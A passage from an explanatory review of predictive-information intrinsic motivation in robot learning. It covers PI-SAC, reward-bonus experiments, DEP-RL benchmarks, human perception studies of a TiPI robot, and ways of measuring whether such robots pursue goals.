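so less likely actions and less likely outcomes pay more. Over time, the agent maximizes the variety of its future paths. If it dies or gets stuck, it loses that variety, and staying alive becomes worthwhile without a separate reward for survival. Unlike PI, the formula has no penalty for unpredictability. With $\beta$ above zero, it even pays the agent to visit places with random outcomes, as in the noisy-television problem.

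*Maximum Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey, 2024) proposes a method that differs even more from PI. A moving body's successive experiences are correlated, but many learning algorithms assume independent data. The method therefore makes the agent spread through its possible states in a way that breaks up these correlations as far as the body allows, while pursuing task reward. PI, by contrast, is high only when successive readings are related.

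### Predictive information as a way to compress what the agent sees

A reinforcement learning agent can also use PI to learn a representation, without being rewarded for any particular behavior. Most of what a camera records is useless for prediction, so the agent can learn a representation $Z$, a short summary of the past $X$ that keeps the information that helps predict the future $Y$.

Lee, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL*, train such a summary by minimizing

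$$\beta\,I(X;Z \mid Y) - I(Y;Z).$$

The first term penalizes details of the past that don't help predict the future, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this compression. The second term rewards information about the future. The agent, PI-SAC, adds this training to Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Only Soft Actor-Critic's usual objective, which combines task reward with some randomness in the actions, trains the agent to choose actions. Learning the summary influences behavior indirectly, by changing the network that processes the images.

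The TiPI rule changes the behavior so that the stream of readings contains more PI, while PI-SAC changes its summary of the recorded stream to capture the PI already there. A summary can't contain more information about the future than the past does, so $I(Y;Z)$ never exceeds $I(X;Y)$. If the camera faced a blank wall, there would be no PI to capture, so an empty summary would satisfy the prediction objective and the objective wouldn't make the agent turn around.

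Lee and colleagues tested PI-SAC on nine simulated control tasks with camera images as input. After 100,000 steps, it scored 460 out of a possible 1,000 at making a two-legged "cheetah" run, while the best of three other methods scored 344. On a walking task, however, it scored 514 and one of the other methods scored 612. These methods also differ in network size and other details, so it is more informative to compare PI-SAC with the same agent without the PI objective. PI-SAC learned faster in that comparison too.

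Moderate compression worked best. On the cheetah task, the summary kept about 947 nats of irrelevant information without compression and almost none at the strongest setting. The best agent's summary kept about 6 nats.

On another task, the summary satisfied the prediction objective but left out information the agent needed. The agent had to move a simulated arm to a target whose position was fixed within each episode but differed between episodes. In training, the summary is used to pick the correct future from a set of recorded alternatives. The target's position alone was enough to do this, so the summary left out the arm. When Lee and colleagues shifted the images by a few random pixels during training, the summary captured both the arm and the target. *Deep RL at Scale* (2023) later used the same kind of PI objective in a fleet of physical robots that sorted waste in office buildings.

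## Does rewarding predictive information help a robot learn a task?

If maximizing predictive information (PI) makes a robot explore the regular movements its body can produce, adding PI to a task's reward might help the robot learn the task. Zahedi and colleagues tested this in 2013 on three simulated tasks. PI sped up early learning when the task reward was hard to find, but it never significantly improved final performance. They advised against combining the two rewards in this way.

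### The combined reward

In the paired episodes described earlier, the learner adds a random change $\epsilon$ to the controller's parameters $\mu$ or subtracts it. If the two episodes earn $r^+$ and $r^-$, each parameter changes by

$$\Delta\mu_i = \alpha\,\epsilon_i\,\frac{r^+ - r^-}{2m - r^+ - r^-},$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $m$ is the highest reward so far. The learner also adjusts the typical size of the random changes.

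The reward for an episode is

$$R = R_{\text{external}} + \beta\,I(S_{t+1};S_t).$$

In the first task, the program divides PI by its maximum possible value, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and sets $\beta$ to a fraction $\gamma$ of the maximum possible external reward. At $\gamma = 5\%$, the maximum PI earns 5% of the reward for a perfect performance. A parallel series of runs replaced PI with sensor entropy, $H(S)$, to test whether rewarding variety alone would work as well.

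Zahedi and colleagues chose the learning rate and the initial size of the random changes that worked best without a bonus, then kept them for all other runs. This gives the learner without a bonus a slight advantage.

### Balancing a pole

In the cart-pole swing-up task, a controller pushes a cart back and forth to swing a pole upright and keep it there. An episode lasts 2,000 steps, or 20 seconds. At each step, the controller earns 2 points minus the cart's distance from the center if the pole is within 5 degrees of vertical, and nothing otherwise.

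Zahedi and colleagues chose this task partly because it conflicts with maximizing PI, which they calculated from the pole's angle. A balanced pole gives an almost constant reading, so its entropy and PI are close to zero, while a pole that keeps swinging has more of both.

They ran each setting 100 times, with 10,000 updates per run, and tried four neural networks. They describe one network in detail because the bonus made the clearest difference there. Every PI weight from 1.25% to 5% sped up learning during the first 4,000 updates. The learner without a bonus then overtook the one with a 5% weight, and by about 5,000 updates it had roughly caught up with those at 2.5% and 3.75%. Only the learner with a 1.25% weight stayed ahead, and the difference wasn't significant. With entropy as the bonus, every weight improved both learning speed and final performance.

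The small weights limit the conflict between balancing and PI. A perfect episode earns 4,000 points, so at 5% the bonus can add at most 200, the reward for one second of perfect balancing. The controller with the highest combined reward can therefore fall at most 200 points short of the best external reward, because the bonus could not make up for a larger loss. Any larger shortfall must come from the search, for example if the learner gets stuck with a controller that only swings the pole.

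Zahedi and colleagues suspect that entropy worked better because PI's penalty for unpredictability dampened exploration. They point out that the cart-pole is already regular, so learning can't reduce the uncertainty about the next angle. But a penalty that was the same for every controller would cancel when the learner subtracts one episode's reward from the other's. Their explanation therefore requires a larger penalty for controllers that swing the pole in more varied ways. That is plausible because the angle alone doesn't show the pole's speed or direction, so more varied swinging can make the next angle harder to predict.

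### Walking and escaping from a trap

The other two tasks used six-legged robots with 12 motorized joints. Calculating the PI of all the joint sensors together would have taken too long, so the program picked 20 of the 66 possible pairs of sensors, calculated the PI of each pair and added the results.

For the walking task, the researchers deliberately made learning easy. The external reward was the distance from the starting point at the end of the episode, and the controller had a structure already known to work well for walking. All six legs shared the same settings, so the robot had only 32 parameters to learn, and 250 updates were enough. Neither PI nor entropy had a noticeable effect, and the averages and spreads over 100 runs were almost identical whatever their weight in the reward. Small improvements in the gait already increased the external reward, so the learner didn't need another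 signal.

In the escape task, the robot started in the middle of a trap and had 25 seconds to get out. Its reward was its distance from the trap at the end of the episode, or zero if it was still inside. The controller was a single layer of tanh neurons with 156 parameters and no built-in walking pattern. The table shows roughly how many updates the robot needed before it reliably got 5 m beyond the trap, averaged over 30 runs per setting.

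| Wall height | No bonus | 1% bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The update formula explains why a bonus helps most with the highest wall. When both episodes end inside the trap, $r^+$ and $r^-$ are both zero and the parameters don't change. The learner keeps trying random variations of the same controller until one escapes. A bonus gives the episode with more varied movement a higher reward, so the update favors that movement, and a robot that moves more is more likely to get over the wall.

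Many measures of activity could break the tie in this way. Predictive information and entropy produced similar results in the trap, so the faster escapes are evidence that rewarding exploration helps, but not that predictability in particular needs to be rewarded.

Robots given a bonus for predictive information ended up performing as well as robots without it, or worse. Once a robot has learned to escape, it can earn more external reward only by getting farther away, but a constant bonus still rewards other movements.

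### Proposed remedies

Zahedi and colleagues kept the weight of the bonus constant because a drive that fades seemed contrary to open-ended learning. Based on their results, they suggest reducing the weight over time, so that the bonus helps early and then disappears.

They also suggest combining the rewards nonlinearly, such as by multiplying them. But a simple product would create new problems in these tasks. A robot inside the trap would score zero whatever its PI, so the bonus could no longer break ties. A perfectly balanced pole would also score almost nothing, because its PI is close to zero.

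Another proposal is to replace the learner's random exploration with changes that follow the slope of PI. PI would then influence what the robot tries, but only the external reward would define success. The final proposal is to test other information measures, including measures of cause and effect in the sensorimotor loop.

### Evolving a snake robot

Evolution can use PI without any external reward. In *Evolving Spatiotemporal Coordination in a Modular Robotic System*, Prokopenko, Gerasimov and Tanev (2006) evolved a simulated snake made of identical spheres, with two motors at each joint. Earlier work had selected such snakes for speed, but they selected only for a form of excess entropy, another name for PI. It measured how much the past angles of some joints revealed about the future angles of the same or other joints.

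The snake had no sensors. Two evolved formulas set the target angles of its joints over time. The formulas could contain sines and cosines, which made rhythmic movement easy to find. Each generation had 200 snakes, and those with the highest excess entropy were the most likely to reproduce.

The evolved snakes moved in a regular way. One crossed obstacles three times as high as its body and passed through a corridor twice as wide as its body. It could still travel at half its normal speed with every third segment disabled.

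Prokopenko and colleagues found that all the fast snakes were well coordinated, but some well-coordinated snakes were slower than those evolved for speed, though they don't report by how much. They argue that coordination may be a better criterion than speed when a snake is trapped and has to make complex movements without going anywhere.

In damaged snake robots, a related measure, excess entropy relative to the remaining unpredictability, increased roughly in proportion to the number of disabled segments. A robot could therefore score higher while moving more slowly.

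### Guiding homeokinesis

A designer can also influence a self-organizing robot while it is learning. Martius, Der and Herrmann call this guided self-organization and describe three ways to do it with homeokinesis. A teacher can supply desired motor commands or sensor readings, an online reward can favor some of the behaviors that emerge, or the designer can specify relationships between motors.

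They argue that weak guidance can be enough because homeokinesis repeatedly brings the robot to states where a tiny disturbance determines what it does next. The single-neuron wheel described earlier shows how this could work. With a feedback strength of 1.1 and no noise, a resting wheel stays at rest. Adding a constant 0.01 to the neuron's input makes the wheel speed up to about 54% of its maximum speed, and subtracting 0.01 makes it turn equally fast in the other direction.

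If the guidance is too strong, the robot follows instructions and stops exploring. Martius, Der and Herrmann want the robot to keep exploring while favoring the behaviors that best fit the guidance. Zahedi and colleagues note that these methods can't handle rewards that arrive after an arbitrary delay, as in the trap, where the robot learns only at the end of an episode whether it has escaped.

### Using DEP to explore

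In *DEP-RL*, Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues (2022) used differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP), the correlation-based rule described earlier, to help simulated bodies with many muscles explore. Their method resembles the proposal to replace random exploration, although DEP doesn't follow the slope of PI.

Random exploration works poorly in such bodies because the muscles' random variations tend to cancel out. Suppose $n$ muscles each contribute $1/n$ of the force on a joint, and each muscle's random variation is independent with variance $\sigma^2$. The total force then has variance $\sigma^2/n$. With 100 muscles, its standard deviation is a tenth of what it would be with a single muscle. If every pair of muscles instead has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 71% of the single-muscle value.

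DEP creates these correlations by strengthening the connections between muscles that change length together. The designer only has to specify which sensor belongs to which muscle and that a muscle shortens when activated.

DEP-RL first lets DEP control the body alone and stores the resulting experience. During training, the learned policy normally controls the body, but DEP takes over at random moments for a fixed number of steps. Schumacher and colleagues tried adding DEP's commands to the policy's, but this made the movement chaotic and hindered learning. The learner improves the policy using only the external reward, so the objective avoids the conflict that a constant PI bonus creates.

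Researchers compared DEP with several kinds of random noise, without any reward, on a two-joint arm as they increased the number of motor commands from 2 to 600. Only DEP moved the hand through its whole reach at every number of commands. They had tuned the other methods separately for each case but DEP only once, on a different arm.

They then added DEP to a standard learning algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO). For the reaching tasks, they also tested both versions with hindsight experience replay, which lets the algorithm learn from failed attempts by treating the position reached as the target. The table gives the best result with and without DEP, averaged over training. The reaching results are success rates, and the others are total rewards.

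| Task | With DEP | Without DEP |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, arm with 6 muscles | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Reaching, arm with 50 muscles | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Reaching, ostrich neck with 52 muscles | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Hopping, human | 472 | 0 |
| Running, ostrich with 120 muscles | 4,432 | 4,064 |
| Running, human with 18 muscles | 1,601 | 1,395 |

The largest difference was in hopping, where the human earned a reward only when its center of mass rose above 1.08 m. MPO alone never reached that height, so, like the robot in the trap, it had no reward to learn from. One DEP run earned the reward by lifting a leg above the shoulders instead of hopping.

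The evidence that DEP improves running is weaker. The difference for the human is not significant. Schumacher and colleagues mark the ostrich result as significant, but the reported spreads are about 700 points on each side, too large for a difference of 368 to be significant across ten runs. With DEP, the ostrich learned faster at first, then got worse and finished about level with MPO, though the best saved policy with DEP still reached the highest top speed. In the human, all five DEP runs examined produced an alternating gait, compared with one of five without DEP.

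### DEP-RL and newer methods

DEP-RL is still a baseline for muscle-driven bodies in 2026, and its advantage over standard algorithms has held up better than its advantage over specialized ones. In *MSK-Bench*, Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four methods on 22 tasks with a simulated human that has 416 muscles. SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization) are standard algorithms, while DynSyn-SAC extends SAC by grouping muscles that act together. The table gives success rates in percent.

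| Tasks | DynSyn-SAC | DEP-RL | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping posture (6) | 57 | 50 | 42 | 0 |
| Locomotion (6) | 81 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Interacting with objects or terrain (10) | 31 | 51 | 3 | 7 |
| All 22 | 52 | 48 | 13 | 3 |

DEP-RL had some success on every task, while DynSyn-SAC failed completely on six. But DynSyn-SAC was almost twice as successful at locomotion. Ou and colleagues caution that their results don't show that any method is statistically better than another.

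In another experiment, language models adjusted the weights in DEP-RL's reward during training. In a matched comparison, the simulated human lasted 417 steps under a fixed reward, 360 when GPT-6 Astra adjusted the weights, and 247 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. The adjusted versions followed the intended movement more closely and used less muscle activation, so changing the reward had mixed effects here too.

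Imitation can work better where recordings of human movement are available. In a separate comparison, a policy trained this way generally beat DEP-RL at standing, jumping, walking and running, but it never climbed the stairs, which DEP-RL sometimes did. After Ou and colleagues added learned corrections and changed the rewards and timing, the imitation policy climbed the stairs every time.

DEP explores without regard to the task, but other researchers direct exploration using the learner's own estimates of future reward. *Scalable Exploration for High-Dimensional Continuous Control via Value-Guided Flow* (2026) introduces a method that shifts randomly chosen actions toward those with higher estimated value, and applies it to a human body with 700 actuators. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) uses the same approach in large-scale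 training.

In a sprinting test, DEP-RL again outperformed the standard approach but did worse than a newer method. In *Lambda-Hold Control*, Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026) trained a 90-muscle body five times with each method, using a reward based on forward speed. With SAC controlling each muscle directly, the body took a step or two and fell. With DEP-RL, it learned to move forward at about 2.6 m/s without falling, though it leaned far forward and had an uneven gait. With the new controller, it reached about 4.7 m/s and explored about two and a half times as many combinations of joint speeds.

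In the new lambda-hold controller, the policy sets a threshold length for each muscle, and a stretch reflex activates the muscle when it exceeds that length. The skeleton links the muscles' lengths, so muscles that stretch together also contract together. DEP has a similar effect, but only while DEP-RL is collecting experience. The new controller keeps the reflex after training, so the policy never has to set muscle activations directly.

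Neither of these 2026 comparisons includes a PI reward. They also leave out MPO without DEP, so they don't show how much DEP contributes to DEP-RL's results. Lee, Lee and Ahn changed DEP-RL's default settings only to suit a shorter simulation step, and further tuning might narrow the gap in speed.

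## Do observers see goals in these robots, and what would test the impression?

In three studies, Marcus Scheunemann and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire let people interact with a rolling robot that used the learning rule for time-local predictive information (TiPI). In two of the studies, people rated it as warmer than a comparison robot, and in one they also rated it as more alive. But no questionnaire scale measured whether people thought the robot had a goal. The robot was also a ball rather than a ring or a humanoid, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about the purpose people seem to see in the Armband.

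### Three studies with a rolling robot

The robot was a Sphero BB8, a toy based on a Star Wars character. Two motorized wheels inside the ball make it roll, and a magnet keeps a small head on top pointing in the direction of travel. Its sensors measure its own movement, such as how fast it turns and accelerates. Every participant met both the adaptive robot, whose connections kept changing under the TiPI rule, and a comparison robot. The researchers randomized and balanced the order.

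Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn (2019) report the first study in *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*. Sixteen people, mostly with a background in computer science, spent about ten minutes with each robot on a table with a hill, a pit and one open edge. The comparison robot started with the same connections as the adaptive one but never changed them. The researchers told participants that the robot's aim was to explore, and asked them to look for a strategy and keep the robot from falling off the table.

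*Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* describes the second study, with 24 participants. This time the table had a wall all the way around, and participants could nudge the robot with a wand. The researchers didn't tell them what the robot was doing and asked them only to find out whether the two robots differed.

The third study, *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge, 2020), had 36 participants and a better comparison robot, which replayed the changes in connections from an earlier TiPI run. Its behavior therefore kept changing too, but the changes were unrelated to what was currently happening to it. The comparison robot also had a sensor for the distance to the wand. Participants met two adaptive robots, one with this sensor and one without.

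The table compares the adaptive robot with the comparison robot in each study, using the adaptive robot with the wand sensor for the third. The effect size $r$ does not show direction, and by convention 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The $p$ value, in brackets, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of robot had no effect on the ratings. The values for the first and third studies come from Scheunemann's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous and Intrinsically Motivated Robots for Sustained Human-Robot Interaction* (2020).

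| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.24 (0.35) | 0.56 (0.007) | 0.33 (0.049) |
| Animacy | 0.11 (0.65) | 0.64 (0.002) | 0.01 (0.96) |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.04 (0.89) | 0.64 (0.002) | 0.15 (0.35) |
| Likeability | 0.10 (0.70) | 0.42 (0.04) | 0.14 (0.40) |
| Competence | 0.07 (0.78) | 0.00 (0.99) | 0.09 (0.58) |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.30 (0.23) | 0.08 (0.72) | 0.02 (0.89) |

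All the significant differences in the table favor the adaptive robot. In the second study, it scored about 0.8 points higher on both the seven-point Warmth scale and the five-point Animacy scale.

The large difference in Animacy probably has little to do with predictive information. In the second study, the adaptive robot controlled each wheel directly and could reverse or wobble, while a built-in balancing program kept the comparison robot upright and moving forward. Most participants said the two behaved very differently, although the researchers describe them as hard to tell apart by eye. In the third study, both robots used the same motor control, and the difference in Animacy was about zero (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.33 points), so a difference as large as the earlier one is unlikely.

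The difference in Warmth held up somewhat better, but it halved to about 0.4 points and would not be significant after a standard correction for that study's three pairwise comparisons. Without the wand sensor, the adaptive robot scored only 0.17 points above the replaying one ($p = 0.39$). According to the thesis abstract, Warmth was significantly higher after every study, but the first study's results contradict this.

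In the first study, Scheunemann and colleagues conclude from a medium-sized effect that people saw the adaptive robot as less intelligent. This overstates the result, because the sample was small and, with $p$ above 0.2, the data are also compatible with no difference.

In the third study, 24 of the 31 participants with a preference picked an adaptive robot as the one they would like to meet again. Two of the three robots were adaptive, so about 21 participants would be expected to do so by chance.

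### Lively, competent, or trying to do something

A robot can seem alive without seeming to have goals. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* cites earlier research in which people saw an object as animate if it changed speed and direction without a visible cause. For the movement to have a purpose, those changes must also serve some outcome. Ratings of warmth don't measure perceived goals either, since the warmth scale covers how happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate and emotional the robot seems.

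In these studies, autonomy means only that no person operated the robot and no script specified its movements. The comparison robots were also autonomous in this sense, apart from the recorded changes in the third study.

Competence comes closest to a judgment about goals, because people usually need some idea of what a robot is supposed to do before they can judge how well it does it. In the second study, average Competence was almost identical for the two robots, and the researchers take this to mean that participants did not assign the robots a similar goal, or any goal. That doesn't follow, because participants may have assigned both robots the same goal and thought them equally good at it, or assigned different goals and given ratings that averaged out. In the third study, the averages were again similar, but participants tended to prefer the robot they rated most competent ($p = 0.007$),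 so individual participants evidently did see differences in competence.

The best evidence on whether observers see goals in these robots is what participants wrote in the first study. Scheunemann lists seven who described the adaptive robot as following edges or walls, including one who wrote that it "was trying to follow the wall". Three called it suicidal because it kept rolling toward the open edge. The researchers had expected people to think the robot was approaching them, but only one participant suggested that it might want attention.

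Some participants saw the movement as self-destruction and another saw the same movement as a request for company, but the robot could sense neither the open edge nor the person standing there. Participants had also heard that the robot was exploring and that they should keep it on the table, which may have encouraged them to look for motives. Their comments show that people use the language of goals for a PI robot, but not how often they would do so unprompted or whether they mean it literally.

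A more direct study would ask people to predict what the robot will do. Suppose an observer thinks the Armband turns around at a wall because it is trying to get back to the other side of the arena. If the experimenter removes the wall just before contact, that observer should expect the robot to turn anyway, while someone who thinks the contact causes the reversal should expect it to roll on. The experimenter could use these predictions to tell whether people who describe the robot as having a goal mean it literally, and could then check which prediction was right.

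### Different starts, blocked routes and moved goals

An experimenter can test whether a system is pursuing a supposed goal by changing its situation and observing how it responds. A system pursuing the goal should reach the same outcome from a different starting point, find another route if its usual one is blocked, and change its behavior accordingly if the experimenter moves the goal.

Passing one of these tests isn't enough. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any starting point, and if someone tilts the bowl, the marble rolls to the new lowest point. But if a small barrier blocks its way down, the marble stays behind it, even if there is an open path a centimeter to the side. Blocking the route is therefore the most demanding of the three tests, provided that another route exists and the system has some way to find it.

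Martius and colleagues did not design their experiments to test for goals, but some of them come close.

| Test | Armband | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Different starts | Ten runs at each update rate, which measured travel rather than arrival at an outcome | Three starting tilts in each environment, compared by connection strengths |
| Blocked route | Walls and an obstacle, with no count of responses and no choice of detour | Not reported |
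| Moved goal | Not reported | Not reported |

The Armband's reversal looks like a response to a blocked route, but turning back is not the same as trying another way past the wall, and a ring that rolls either forward or backward has few other ways to try. The 40-second recording also doesn't show whether the robot is trying to get away from walls. It rolls from one wall straight to the other, over and over, so either it isn't trying to avoid walls or, having no distance sensor, it can't tell that the other wall is there.

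A better test would place the Armband in arenas of different widths, with walls that the experimenter can move or remove during a run. The replay method from the third human study could serve as a control. The experimenter would record all the changes in the Armband's connections and offsets during one run, then replay them in an arena where the wall is a meter farther away. Turning the learning rule off wouldn't work as a control, because the robot then stops. If the robot still reversed at the new wall during the replay, the reversal wouldn't depend on how the rule responds to contact. If it reversed there only with the live rule, that response would be necessary. Even this result would show only that the robot is sensitive to the wall, not that it has a goal concerning it.

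The humanoid's connection strengths ended up grouped by environment whatever its initial tilt, so it seems to pass the test of different starts. But the starts differed by only a few degrees, and the result shows convergence in connection strengths rather than in an outcome in the world. If the supposed goal of the humanoid in the pit is to climb out, a test should measure how often it gets out and whether it does so from different positions.

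In another test, the experimenter could lock the joint that the humanoid uses most and see whether it reaches the same outcome with the rest of its body. The experimenter could also lower one side of the pit to move the easiest exit. The humanoid senses only its joint angles, so it could detect the change only by pushing against that side. If it spent no more time there after contact than before, an attempt to escape would be a poor explanation of its movements. If it spent more time there, the experimenter would still need to rule out that the lower wall gives its arms more room to swing.

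### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Even good behavioral results don't show how much better a goal explains them than a mechanism does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate this. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a system from its physical makeup and predicting it as if it had beliefs and desires. The paper defines a "device" as a rule that maps inputs to outputs and an "agent" as a system described by the function it optimizes.

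A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it turns the heating on below a certain temperature" and "it tries to keep the room near that temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, even when it just maps each board position to a move, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than its enormous list of weights. So reacting only to its present readings doesn't by itself make the Armband a device in this sense.

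To compare the two kinds of description, let $M_g$ be the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals under consideration, and $M_d$ the same average over all the mechanical rules. If both kinds of description are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

Orseau and colleagues apply this to a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons, which are the possible goals. A device's only inputs are what is in the cell ahead and which way it last moved. These make 24 situations, and the device's rule gives an action for each. Their example device follows walls by moving in its last direction until there is a wall ahead, then turning. A participant in the first human study described much the same behavior as "trying".

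We can apply the formulas to a simpler case that resembles the Armband between its walls. Suppose the triangle moves straight back and forth between the ends of a corridor that takes ten steps to cross and has a balloon at each end. The triangle can be described as a device that repeats its last move unless it faces a wall, or as an agent that heads for one balloon, then switches goals and heads for the other.

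Because people change their minds, Orseau and colleagues give an agent a probability of $1/(t+1)$ of switching goals after step $t$. The table assumes that the agent always takes the best step toward its current goal, that the two balloons are the only goals, and that the triangle starts out facing the direction it first moves.

| Steps observed | Reversals | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|
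| 10 | 0 | 98% |
| 40 | 3 | over 99.9% |
| 80 | 7 | 83% |
| 100 | 9 | 1% |

The behavior stays the same, but the better description changes from agent to device. The agent description does well at first because "it is going to the balloon" predicts every step, whereas the device description has to learn the right action for each situation. After a few turns at the wall, the device description gives the next turn a high probability, while the agent description gives each further change of goal a lower one. Orseau and colleagues likewise say that a system that switches goals counts as an agent only if it switches rarely.

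The choice of possible goals matters just as much. If the agent is assumed to keep a single goal but may make mistakes, half of its first 40 steps count as mistakes. The same 40 steps, which looked over 99.9% agent-like in the table, then favor the device description by more than four trillion to one.

For the Armband, then, a short recording might favor describing the robot as an agent that occasionally changes goals, while a longer one might favor describing it as a device. The answer also depends on what the observer knows. Martius and colleagues have the robot's equations, which predict every motor command exactly in a noise-free simulation. An observer who has only a video can't use them and may predict the robot's behavior better by assuming it has a goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer, which is why they call their definition relative.

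### Scoring a goal by its predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which also measures how well a goal predicts behavior but compares the goal with random choice instead of with a mechanism. MEG requires a causal model of how a system's decisions affect the world, and a utility function, which scores each outcome. For each average level of utility, it uses the policy that achieves this level while otherwise being as random as possible. The MEG score is how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the system's actions than a uniform guess does.

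The wheel controller from the lone robot of Zahedi and colleagues gives a simple example. After a slow reading, it keeps the wheel's direction with probability 0.95 and reverses it with probability 0.05. Treat this as a single choice between two actions, "keep" and "reverse", and suppose that the proposed utility is 1 for keeping direction and 0 for reversing. The most random policies for this utility have the form

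$$\pi_\beta(\text{keep}) = \frac{e^\beta}{1+e^\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favors higher utility. The best fit is $\beta = \ln 19 \approx 2.9$, which gives exactly 0.95. A uniform guess gives each action a probability of 0.5, so the score is

$$0.95\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.5} + 0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.5} \approx 0.71\text{ bits}.$$

For one choice between two actions, the value ranges from zero, for a controller that tosses a fair coin, to 1 bit, for one that never reverses. By this measure, the wheel controller is strongly directed toward keeping its direction, although no rule rewarded it for that. Its table changed to increase predictive information, and persistent motion was one way to do so.

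The score covers only the choices after a slow reading, is calculated one step ahead, and treats the four speed commands as two. Using all four commands still gives 0.71 bits if the utility rewards direction alone, because two commands go each way. But a utility that rewards only the controller's most likely command, such as "fast backward" when the wheel is moving slowly backward, gives 1.63 of 2 possible bits. A utility predicts the controller's choices better when it is modeled more closely on them.

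The 0.71 bits measure how much better the fitted policy predicts the controller's choices than guessing does. Someone who knows the policy gives the controller's actual choices a typical probability (the geometric mean) of about 82%, compared with 50% for someone who guesses. The score doesn't show how the controller came to behave this way. A biased coin toss programmed to keep its direction 95% of the time would get the same score.

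A defender of MEG could reply that this result is correct. If goal-directedness means that a goal helps predict what a system does, then the controller is somewhat directed toward keeping its direction, however its table was produced. Animals also have goals that nobody explicitly rewarded. The objection applies only if a high score is meant to show what the learning rule was increasing.

The other possible reply is that the utility is badly chosen because it rewards the action itself. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that any such measure must avoid counting every policy as the perfect pursuit of some utility made to fit it. MEG can do this by restricting utilities to variables other than the system's actions, such as the states of its environment. That would rule out a reward for issuing a particular command.

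It hardly changes the score in the wheel example, though. The lone robot's wheel nearly always turns in the direction its controller commands, so the utility can reward the wheel's next direction, which is a state. A utility for distance covered in the next step would also score 0.71 bits if keeping direction always gained the same extra distance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that rescaling a utility leaves the score unchanged, and here the two utilities differ only in scale. The score therefore can't show whether the controller is "trying" to keep its direction or to cover ground. An experiment could distinguish these goals by making them require different actions, for example with a treadmill that carries the robot forward only when its wheels reverse.

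Scored the same way, the chain of three robots gets a much lower result than the lone robot. Each of its controllers keeps its direction with a probability of only about 0.6, for a score of 0.03 bits. All six together score about 0.17 bits if their choices are independent, compared with 1.43 bits for the lone robot's two controllers. Yet the chain explores faster. An observer who judged by its long trails would probably see more purpose in it, but much of its persistence comes from the hinges and the robots' inertia. MEG measures only the controllers' choices, which makes it useful for separating control from physics in bodies like the Armband's, where physics contributes so much to the behavior.

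Applying MEG to the Armband would take more preparation. The published experiments are small and concern policies in Markov decision processes, simplified worlds in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The Armband has 18 continuous motor commands, and the state would have to include its connections, which change as it moves. The researcher would also have to propose utilities in advance, such as distance from the nearest wall or progress in the current direction, and score each one in arenas with different wall positions. If a utility fitted in one arena also predicted the robot's commands in the others, that would be much better evidence of a goal than a high score in a single recording.

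## Is maximizing predictive information itself a goal?

Even if the Armband isn't trying to get away from a wall, it could still have the goal of raising its predictive information (PI). Whether it has this goal depends on what its learning rule actually does and on what a system needs to count as having a goal.

### The case for a goal

Martius and colleagues derived their rule by calculating which changes to a robot's connections raise its time-local predictive information (TiPI). When TiPI rises, it therefore does so by design, and we can explain why the connections changed as they did by citing the effect on TiPI.

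Rules that raise PI also do so in different ways in different bodies. In the linear examples, a controller attached to a swinging body learns to push in time with the swing, while a controller attached to a wheel near rest strengthens its feedback until the wheel starts to turn. These movements have little in common physically, but both raise PI.

The robots usually fall short of the highest possible PI, but that also doesn't settle whether maximizing it is their goal. People say a chess program is trying to win even though it doesn't play perfectly.

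Dennett (1971) also used chess programs as his main example in *Intentional Systems*, which described three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which for a computer means following its program. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the system has certain information and goals, and predicts that it will do the most reasonable thing given those. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of the time had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent could predict them better by asking which move was best.

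In 1971, Dennett treated the choice of stance as a practical matter and held that a person could switch stances at will. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and argued that any system whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance really does have beliefs. He applied the stance to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough, and even to lightning, which "wants" to find the best way to the ground.

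If a thermostat qualifies to some degree, a PI robot seems to qualify too. Someone who assumes only that the robot wants high PI can predict that it will neither lie still nor thrash about at random. *The intentional stance* uses a thought experiment to argue that such predictions can pick out something real. Martians who predicted every human movement from physics alone would still miss objective patterns in human behavior if they never thought of people as having beliefs and desires. Someone who calculated every command of the Armband from its equations might likewise miss what the ring has in common with the wheel.

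### The case against a goal

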